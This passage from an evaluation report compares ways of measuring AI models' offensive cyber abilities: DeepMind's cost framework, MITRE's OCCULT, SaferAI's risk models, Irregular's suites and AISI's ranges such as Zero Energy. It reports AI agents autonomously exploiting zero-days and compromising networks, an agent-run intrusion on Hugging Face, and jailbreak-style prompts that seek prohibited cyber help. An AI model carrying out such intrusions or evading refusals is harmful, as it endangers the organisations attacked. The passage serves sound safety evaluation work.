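- **"Hardened" systems.** OpenAI describes both expert-led targets as hardened, while the outside laboratory Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The companies may mean different things by the word, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the industry has no agreed standard for it.
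- **"Without human intervention".** The experts noticed the missing protections and asked for a second attempt. They were correcting their own set-up, and gave no technical help, so this counts only slightly against the finding.

OpenAI's own summary of the finding also fits the first condition and nearly paraphrases it, with slightly weaker wording about human involvement. The company says Astra discovered unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turned them into exploits "without a person guiding each step".

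There is much less evidence for the second condition. Breaking out of a browser is an end-to-end exploit, because it goes from a malicious file to running commands on the machine. An end-to-end attack would also include choosing a way into an organisation, moving through its network and reaching a goal there. None of OpenAI's own results covers that sequence, though Irregular's tests included some longer offensive tasks.

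OpenAI's threat model includes the later steps of an attack. Its scenarios are a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, the company asks whether Astra makes it easier to find flaws, develop exploits, chain steps together and sustain an intrusion. Its published tests provide much more evidence about flaws and exploits than about chaining steps or sustaining an intrusion. An exploit may be the main bottleneck in the first scenario, but in the other two, an attacker with an excellent exploit could still fail inside the network.

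The gap didn't affect the decision, because meeting one condition was enough to require the strictest safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities and trained it to refuse more requests. On a set of prompts meant to trick models into giving prohibited cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The benchmarks tested Astra without its production safeguards, so the scores show what it can do rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

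The Hugging Face intrusion, which did not involve Astra, was closer to the second condition than most of the evidence about Astra was. No person directed the agents, but the weaknesses they exploited were mostly ordinary, so it is doubtful that the target counted as hardened. An unreleased model did most of the work, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was rated only High. Agents had therefore carried out a long operation against a live target before OpenAI declared any model Critical, a decision it based mainly on exploits.

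## What does an evaluation built on the attack chain measure, and what does it assume?

OpenAI had strong evidence about Astra's exploits but much less about the rest of an attack. One way to cover the rest is to divide an attack into stages, test a model on the important ones and combine the results. Google DeepMind, MITRE and the French non-profit SaferAI have each published a method that uses stages, but they treat the results differently. DeepMind looks at costs, which add up across an attack. SaferAI multiplies probabilities, and MITRE mostly reports each result separately.

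### Google DeepMind's framework

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that AI's main risk in cybersecurity is that it makes the expensive parts of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take experts months, which keeps most attackers from trying. The DeepMind team wants to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves, and compares this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

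The method has four steps:

1. Choose a basket of typical attack chains.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each chain.
3. Design or find tests that show how far a model reduces the cost of those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score", which is higher the more the model could save an attacker.

To choose the basket, DeepMind analysed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. It picked seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection (slipping commands to a database through a website), zero-day attacks and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page). The paper's examples of these attempts are mostly single tasks,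 such as researching a known flaw or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. The basket therefore reflects people's use of AI as an assistant, before there was much evidence of agents running attacks.

To find the bottlenecks, DeepMind used incident data from Mandiant and a survey of ten offensive security experts at Google. The experts considered 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. They estimated the working days and other expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. They gave ranges instead of single figures, as in *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling*. DeepMind converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

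| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

The counts in the middle column add up to 34, so an average attack had two or three bottlenecks. The bottlenecks also varied a lot between attacks. Without SolarWinds, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%, which implies that this stage accounted for about 97% of the cost of SolarWinds. An evaluator who tested only weaponization, the most expensive stage on average, would have missed nearly everything that made SolarWinds hard.

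Rodriguez and colleagues do not calculate a cost differential score or give a formula for one. They chart where AI might reduce costs for six of the seven attack types, leaving out cross-site scripting.

### The trial of Gemini 2.0 Flash

DeepMind tried out the framework on an experimental version of its Gemini 2.0 Flash model, using 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). Some involved exploiting a single machine or service, some required the model to avoid detection, and others took place in simulated networks. The model could run 30 commands per challenge.

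It solved 11 of the 50. These were both of the trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. DeepMind also reported success rates for four groups of skills:

| Skill | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and attribution) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
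| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only percentages. If each challenge belongs to one group, the counts in the last column are the only ones that match the percentages and add up to 11 of 50. Solving one more challenge would have doubled the rate for reconnaissance or exploitation, so small differences between these stages mean very little.

The groups may also have differed in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security partly because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. If so, the 40% partly reflects the format of the puzzles. The groups also don't correspond exactly to stages of the kill chain. Exploit development counts as vulnerability exploitation here, but in the kill chain it belongs to weaponization, along with malware development.

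The trial measured whether the model could solve challenges, but the framework is about cost. To estimate cost from the trial's results, an evaluator would need to know how long a person takes on the same tasks and how much work remains when the model fails. A model with a 40% success rate doesn't necessarily reduce the cost of a stage by 40%, because the reduction could be much smaller if someone has to check every answer, or much larger if the model can keep trying until it succeeds.

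The model was also best at operational security, which DeepMind considers mainly relevant to installation and to command and control. In the expert survey, those two stages made up only 9.6% of the cost of an average attack, so a model that did them for free would reduce the total by about a tenth. This probably understates the value of operational security, because the survey covered the cost of labour and equipment, and an attacker who gets caught can lose everything spent on the earlier stages.

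Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and thought that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale. That was a reasonable reading of the results, but models have since gone far beyond them. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, finds that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did. In RAND's earlier study, even people with AI tools almost never solved the harder challenges. GPT-6 Astra, released after April 2026, found and exploited zero-days in real software.

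### MITRE's OCCULT

MITRE's evaluation framework, OCCULT, uses ATT&CK to decide what to test and how to present the results. *What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) classifies each test case by the area of offensive ability it covers, how much reasoning it needs and what role the model plays. Roles include answering an operator's questions as an assistant and helping to direct the operation. The test cases are independent, and evaluators can combine any of them into a benchmark.

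The team built three benchmarks. The first is a set of multiple-choice questions, in which a single scenario covers 46 techniques and all 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. In the second, the model answers questions about accounts and permissions in an invented Windows network, and the team compares its answers with those of an established analysis tool. In the third, the model works in a simulated network called CyberLayer, choosing from more than 60 actions based on real tools.

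The results for the multiple-choice scenario show right and wrong answers for each technique. Models got about 70% right overall. They did well on questions about gathering network information and badly on those about guessing passwords by brute force. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was answering over 90% of the questions correctly by February 2025.

Multiplying these scores together wouldn't give the probability that an attack succeeds, because a model that answers 90% of the questions about lateral movement doesn't have a 90% chance of moving through a network. The 2024 presentation doesn't multiply them. Defenders can use it to see which techniques a model knows about, but they have to judge for themselves what this means for a whole attack.

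The CyberLayer results better reflect how an agent works. In one test, each model had to move from one machine to another, and the team counted the actions it took over 15 runs. Failed or repeated actions made the score worse but didn't end the test. The score therefore includes the extra actions spent on retries, which a pass-or-fail score for the same stage would leave out.

### SaferAI's risk models

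SaferAI tries to estimate how many dollars of damage attackers do with AI each year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. Every model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

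The evaluation estimates an attack's probability of success by dividing the attack into ATT&CK tactics. It includes a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack, so the attacker must succeed at every included tactic. The worked example concerns criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. It leaves out persistence, for instance, because an intruder who works quickly may not need lasting access. The table gives the evaluation's best estimates without AI.

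| Tactic | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% |
| Execution | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | 70% |
| Discovery | 85% |
| Lateral movement | 65% |
| Collection | 90% |
| Command and control | 90% |
| Exfiltration | 85% |
| Impact (encrypting the data) | 80% |

Reconnaissance and resource development count as certain, because an attempt begins only once they are complete. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives a 6.4% chance of success. The best estimates for the other factors are 10 such groups and 200 attempts per group each year, or 2,000 attempts and about 128 successes a year. Each success costs the victim about $815,000 on average, including recovery and the expected ransom payment, so the total is roughly $104 million a year. SaferAI samples from a range of values for each factor, so its average will differ from this total.

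Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each tactic given success at the one before it in their list, then multiply these probabilities. They point out that the list need not match the order of the attack, so their method avoids the criticism that the kill chain assumes a fixed order. The method does assume that every tactic in the model is necessary.

To estimate the effect of AI, they use two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which is based on 40 real software flaws. For a given benchmark task, experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve it. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware example, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security specialists, did it for the other eight risk models.

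In the one case where both Claude and humans made estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The eight models that rely on Claude alone may therefore understate the risk. SaferAI found that AI available in October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but it advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

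### Can stages be scored separately?

A test of one stage has to supply whatever the earlier stages would have produced. For example, a test of lateral movement might give the agent a working password. In a real intrusion, the agent would have to steal that password and might set off an alert while doing so. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would have reached this stage with a password and without being detected.

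Irregular, the company that supplied DeepMind's 50 challenges, similarly argues in *CyScenarioBench* that benchmarks of isolated tasks miss the "dependency structure" of real campaigns. This criticism applies only partly to DeepMind's challenges, because the simulated networks required the model to combine several skills and adapt to defences. But DeepMind sorted the results by skill, so a reader can't tell how well the model did when it had to combine skills.

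SaferAI's conditional probabilities account for some of this dependence, because experts estimate the chance of lateral movement given that the intruder has already succeeded at discovery. But the method scores each tactic only as a success or a failure. An intruder who got in unnoticed and one who left obvious traces are both scored as succeeding at initial access, though the second is more likely to get caught later. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend modelling partial success in future.

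### What retries do to the total

The effect of retries compounds across stages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has seven stages and an agent has a 60% chance of success at each. With one try per stage, it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.6⁷). With three independent tries per stage, its chance of passing each one rises to 93.6% (1 − 0.4³) and its overall chance to about 63%. Multiplying the single-try success rates would therefore underestimate the agent's chance of completing the attack with retries by a factor of more than 20.

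The opposite error is to treat every retry as independent of earlier attempts. Some failures have a lasting cause, and any failure may alert the defenders. DeepMind saw signs of lasting failure in its trial, where the model sometimes kept trying minor variations on an approach that wasn't working.

The table shows how much these two problems can matter. In the rows with lasting failures, there is a 20% chance that the agent can never pass a given stage, and otherwise it has a 75% chance on each try. Its chance on the first try is still 60% (0.8 × 0.75), so a test that allowed only one try wouldn't reveal the lasting failures. In the rows with detection, each failed try has a 10% chance of ending the attack.

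| Tries per stage | What happens after a failure | Chance of completing all seven stages |
|---|---|---|
| One | The attack ends | 3% |
| Three | Each retry is independent | 63% |
| Three | Independent retries, with a risk of detection | 46% |
| Three | Half of first failures are lasting | 19% |
| Three | Half of first failures are lasting, with a risk of detection | 15% |

If failures are lasting, even unlimited tries and no detection would raise the total only to 21% (0.8⁷). A success rate for each stage doesn't show why the agent fails, which an evaluator needs to know to choose between these rows.

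A shared cause can also make the overall success rate higher than the product of the stage scores. Suppose an agent succeeds at all seven stages against the 60% of companies with weak security and fails at all seven against the rest. It scores 60% at each stage, but it completes 60% of its attacks on the first try, not the 3% that multiplying the scores gives. Multiplying therefore underestimates the attacker's success when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

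Existing scores may already include retries. DeepMind's 30 commands allowed the model several tries at a simple challenge but perhaps only one at a complicated one. SaferAI asks experts for a single probability that covers every use of a tactic in an attack, and its reasoning about execution includes the possibility that an attacker whose first technique fails could try another. Adding three more tries to its 50% would therefore count some tries twice.

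This approach keeps SaferAI's arithmetic valid but gives the experts a hard job. For lateral movement, they must estimate how many times an intruder would need to move, how often each move would fail and whether a method that worked once would work again, then combine these into one number. SaferAI also defines an AI model's ability by the hardest benchmark task it completes in a single attempt, so an agent's persistence can affect the result only if the experts allow for it.

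SaferAI sometimes breaks a tactic down into alternative techniques. If either of two techniques is enough and the attacker can try both, the formula assumes that they succeed or fail independently, so two techniques with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance of success. But if they always succeed or fail together, for example because the same security software blocks both, the true chance is still 50%.

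### Does the bottleneck stay in place?

DeepMind's framework tests the stages of an attack that were most expensive before AI. If AI cut the cost of weaponization to a tenth and changed nothing else, the total cost of an attack would fall by about a third, based on the survey's averages. Weaponization would drop from 36% of the total to about 5%, so it would no longer be a bottleneck by DeepMind's definition. Exploitation would rise from just under 10% to about 14% and delivery from 8% to about 12%, so both would become bottlenecks only because the total had shrunk. Tests designed around the old bottlenecks would still measure progress on weaponization, even though it would barely limit attackers by then.

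The survey asked about a human expert working without AI, and the stages that take such an expert the most effort may not be the hardest for an AI agent. An agent may easily read thousands of files, which would take a person weeks, but struggle with something a person does without thinking. The framework's focus on human effort makes sense for measuring how much work AI saves a human attacker, but it is less suited to predicting where an autonomous agent will get stuck.

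SaferAI's ransomware model doesn't have a single bottleneck in the same sense. Execution has the lowest probability, but raising it from 50% to 100% would only double the chance of a successful attack, from 6.4% to 12.8%, because most attempts would still fail at other tactics. Raising collection from 90% to 100% would increase the total to just 7.1%. Improving the weaker tactics therefore helps more, but AI has to help with several of them to make the attack reliable.

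The method also limits how much AI can raise the estimated chance of a successful attack. To save the experts' time, SaferAI did not ask how AI would change any probability that was already 85% or higher. In the ransomware example, this leaves discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration at their original values, so the estimate could not exceed 59% even if AI made every other tactic certain to succeed. This limit hardly mattered for the AI of 2025, whose estimate was far below it, but for a much more capable agent the steps assumed to be easy would determine the result.

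### The case for scoring stages

DeepMind designed its framework partly to help defenders, who can use the results for individual stages without multiplying them together. If a model is suddenly much better at avoiding detection, a company can improve its monitoring before anyone knows how often the model would complete a whole attack. A single score for the whole attack wouldn't show what had improved. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest using the results to make simulated attacks on a company's own systems more realistic and to measure how much a particular defence raises an attacker's costs.

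But the stage that costs an attacker most is not always the best one to spend money defending. In SaferAI's ransomware example, halving either the chance of execution or the chance of collection reduces the overall chance from 6.4% to 3.2%, so a defender should pick whichever is cheaper. This holds only if attackers can't get around the improved defence, so it matters whether a tactic is necessary to the attack.

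DeepMind's answer to moving bottlenecks is to keep updating the attack chains, the bottleneck analysis and the tests. Murray and colleagues likewise expect to revise and retire their models as cybercrime changes. Updating can correct an outdated set of attack chains, but it depends on records of recent attacks, and few detailed ones exist for autonomous agents. DeepMind would also have to change its survey, because an expert's estimate of what the Hugging Face intrusion would have cost a person would be of little help in identifying which parts were expensive for 700 agents working at once.

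## Do results on separate skills predict success in whole operations?

Testers can check whether scores on separate stages predict success in a whole operation by having the same models attempt one. Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, have each tested GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. On some separate skills, the two models scored within a few percentage points of each other. On AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

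### Irregular's three suites

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the models on three test suites. The Atomic Challenges are 22 well-defined tasks in three skill areas. CyScenarioBench has ten longer scenarios, in which the model has to plan an attack, carry it through several stages and recover when something goes wrong. FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real software and hardware, each with a set goal but no planted flaw or defined way to reach the goal.

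| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges: network attacks | Well-defined tasks in a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: exploitation | Find and exploit software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges: evasion | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry an attack through several stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a set goal on a real system | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

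Astra's improvement looks modest in the first row partly because a model that already scores 94% can gain only six points. The failure rate in exploitation fell from 15% to zero, a bigger proportional drop than in the scenarios, where it fell from 73% to 41%. The Atomic suite did register a large improvement, but it couldn't measure how large, because a much stronger model than Astra would also score 100%.

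Small differences in reliability also matter much more in a long operation. Irregular measured average scores of 93.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.4% for Astra. If those were their chances of getting each step right in a scenario where all 20 steps had to succeed, Sol would complete 27% of such scenarios and Astra 59%. A difference of less than four points per step would more than double the success rate, but would be hard to detect with a suite of 22 tasks. Better planning could have the same effect, and Irregular's scores can't show whether reliability or planning explains Astra's result.

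The scenarios must involve more than a series of easy tasks, though. Astra never failed an Atomic task in network attacks or exploitation, yet it failed the scenarios 41% of the time. Some steps in the scenarios are presumably harder, and the model has to decide for itself which steps to take. Poor evasion may also lower its success rate, but better evasion can't explain the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models' evasion scores were almost the same.

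Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Both challenges it never solved must have tested evasion, since it had perfect scores in the other two areas. The evasion challenges are therefore the only part of the suite that can still measure progress.

On CyScenarioBench, Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, but not reliably. That count would matter more to an attacker who can start again after a failure, while the 59% success rate would matter more to one who expects to get caught after a single failure.

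Even success on a real system may be only part of an attack. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra found a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape it.

### Time horizons on narrow tasks

AISI runs its own suite of narrow tasks, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacking websites. It summarises the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed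 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which means the horizon was growing nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

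Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks in AISI's suite that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite can't show how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail. Irregular's Atomic Challenges have the same problem, although they are much shorter than AISI's tasks.

AISI delays the problem by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI keep comparing models over time, but the scores understate what the models can do. For example, GPT-5.5 solved only five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, but it solved the sixth every time when AISI removed the limit.

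A low fixed budget can also understate the ability of newer models more than that of older ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones, and included AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and one cyber range. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting success as a curve over a range of budgets. The low end of the curve is relevant to attackers with little money, and the high end to well-funded ones.

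Models need many tokens to carry out a whole operation. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on a cyber range, 40 times the limit for its narrow tasks, and thinks performance would keep improving with more. A low score on a narrow task may therefore be a poor guide to performance in a whole operation, simply because the model had fewer tokens to work with.

### The 32-step and 7-step ranges

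AISI used to adapt public capture-the-flag tasks. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute began to build its own ranges because those tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

One of the early ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither has active defenders, and the model starts both with access to the network.

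Scores rose quickly. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that, with 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

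A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure small improvements. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes would still occur by chance about 37% of the time.

AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, or just under 40 minutes for each of its 32 steps. Mythos Preview could reliably solve single tasks that take an expert a full working day, yet even the newer version failed four of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, whose steps are much shorter. A small chance of failure at each step could explain this, even if the model was good at combining skills. A model with a 98.4% chance of completing each of 32 steps would complete all of them only 60% of the time.

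Capture-the-flag scores distinguished the models that could finish The Last Ones range from one that couldn't. gentic.news, a technology news site, gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, although AISI's own April figure for Mythos Preview was 73%. GPT-5.4 never finished the range. The small gap between the other two didn't predict which would finish more often. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.5 scored higher but finished twice, while Mythos Preview finished three times.

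### What a count of steps can measure

Counting the steps each model completes lets AISI compare models that all fail to finish. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, so scoring only full completions would have given every model from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 a zero and hidden the progress between them.

But some steps take much longer than others. In the best run before Mythos Preview, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours that an expert was then estimated to need (43%). The ten remaining steps would have taken an expert about 48 minutes each on average, three times as long as the completed ones. Counting steps therefore made the model look much closer to finishing than it was. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole range, which suggests that these times are rough.

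An average over several attempts can also be misleading. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April, but three of its ten runs completed the attack, and the other seven failed after about 18 steps on average, not far past the middle of the attack.

A failed operation also doesn't show which skill the model lacks. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, which AISI built to test attacks on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI drew no conclusion about its industrial skills. A separate test of those skills would have been more informative, because the model wouldn't have had to get through the office network first.

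### Zero Energy, a network without a planted route

A tester can count steps only if someone has defined them in advance. SpecterOps (2026), a security company that builds cyber ranges, advertises scenarios with "known successful completion paths". It designed and built AISI's early ranges, according to an AISI testimonial in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Models can choose their own methods, but the designers have built in at least one way to reach the goal.

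SpecterOps also helped AISI build Zero Energy, which has no planted route. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its security architecture. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines.

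Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models an objective and nothing else. They had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section of the company's network, and prove it by recovering one protected administrator secret. They started without any login credentials for the network.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
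|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that some coverage compared this time with the five months people had spent building the range. That comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed.

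Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, rather than only applying known techniques. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, perhaps because a model that can find a planted weakness has less need for research. This work is hard to assign to a stage because an experiment on a service can be both an attempt to break in and a way to learn how the service works.

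### Scoring by objective

AISI counted a run as successful if the model reached the goal by any route, and then compared the successful runs by time, tokens and cost. Accepting any route is closer to an attacker's view than ExploitGym's rule, which gives a model no credit for succeeding through an unintended flaw.

The disadvantage is that the published results include no partial score, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.6 Sol got most of the way to the research section or barely started. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

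Once models succeed, time and cost are useful for comparing them. The two Astra models both had perfect records, but the newer one was 2.8 times as fast and cost 61% less. These figures partly reflect OpenAI's server speed and prices rather than the models' skill. Still, they are close to what DeepMind wanted to estimate for each stage of an attack, which was the cost to the attacker.

FrontierCyber is another way to grade models without counting steps towards a single goal. It sets many challenges, each marked pass or fail, and a model's score is the share it passes. Irregular can therefore measure gradual progress.

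That works best if the goals range from easy to hard, but difficulty is hard to judge when nobody knows the solution. Irregular sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of those labelled Easy, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, so the labels didn't predict its success. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on Hard than on Medium. Similarly, AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say by how much.

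A challenge without a planted route may also have no solution. Neither model solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, which could mean the targets are secure or the models aren't good enough yet. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy is easier to interpret because Astra's success shows a route existed.

### How whole was the operation?

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions. Several other conditions made the attack easier or shorter than a real one.

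The most important was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly, when they should have had to compromise the company's outward-facing machines first. They still had no credentials, but AISI describes them as starting from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test therefore can't show whether they could have broken in from outside. If the designers had planted a route, they could have compared it with what the models did, but on an open range any error in the set-up may become part of the solution.

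The operation also ended early, because the models only had to recover an administrator's secret. They didn't have to steal research data or keep their access afterwards. In terms of the kill chain, Zero Energy mainly tested exploitation and one part of the last stage, moving through a network.

No person or AI system was watching for intruders, so the models could act as conspicuously as they liked unless the automated protection blocked them. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections for credentials because it worked badly on the simulated machines, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. But the network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that real companies accumulate, so it may have offered fewer ways in than most real networks.

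The models also worked without internet access or human help. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and expects that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve them. It didn't measure how much the models would add to a human attacker's abilities, so Zero Energy tests only their autonomy.

Despite these conditions, Zero Energy is much better evidence of sustained, autonomous attack than the exploit tests that OpenAI relied on in September, and AISI thinks it supports the company's Critical rating. The perfect records are also unlikely to be luck. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra was reliable on that network but are much weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one.

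### When is a whole operation easier than its parts?

Astra solved 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges but got through AISI's hardened network every time. The two organisations used different targets and budgets, which could explain the gap, but so could a general difference between tests of separate skills and tests of whole operations.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of passing each step, and every route to the goal takes three steps. It succeeds 22% of the time if there is one route and it gets one try, but 91% of the time if there are ten separate routes and it can try them all. A tester who knew only the success rate per step couldn't tell which figure to expect. Finishing the operation is harder than passing any single step on a range with one planted route, but it can be easier than a typical step on an open network, where the model can abandon whatever it finds too difficult.

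A large budget also pushes success rates towards 0% or 100%. Retries can turn a small chance of success into near certainty, but they don't help a model that has no chance. If each model had only one attempt, the two would score almost the same. This might explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra were so far apart on Zero Energy. Astra's median run there used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit on AISI's narrow tasks.

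Scores on separate skills have been a fair guide to which of two models is better at whole operations, at least when the gap between them is large, but a poor guide to how often a model will succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on network tasks but failed every attempt on Zero Energy. Astra scored 100%, then completed 59% of one set of scenarios and all of its finished runs on a network that looked harder. High scores are more useful as a warning, because testers have little reason to assume that a longer attack is beyond a model with nearly perfect scores on exploitation.

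This comparison rests on very little data. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are the only two models with published results on both Irregular's suites and Zero Energy, and both come from OpenAI. AISI leaves its ranges out of its time horizons because it had only two ranges when it published the time horizons. The comparison is least certain for evasion. Astra scored worst and improved least on this skill, and the ranges barely test it because nobody is trying to catch the model.

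The ranges are also designed for one agent to do all the work from the start. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model build on a different model's progress against a target, which saved it time and money. If an earlier intruder has partly compromised a real network, an agent may be able to complete an attack there without the skills it lacks.

Results on whole ranges may not carry over to real attacks either. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, but GTG-1002 had already used Claude to break into several organisations in 2025. Claude had human help, and the group could succeed even if most of its targets kept it out. Breaking into an organisation is also easier than taking over its whole network, which AISI's range requires.

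## What would an evaluation of continuous operation need?

AISI built Zero Energy to test whether a model can find its own way through a network (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). A test of continuous operation needs that freedom, because a fixed route would determine the agent's next steps in advance. But Zero Energy lacks most of the other features that evaluators have asked for. The network stays the same throughout a run, nobody defends it, and the attack ends when the agent recovers one secret. Other tests fill some of these gaps, though most fill only one or two.

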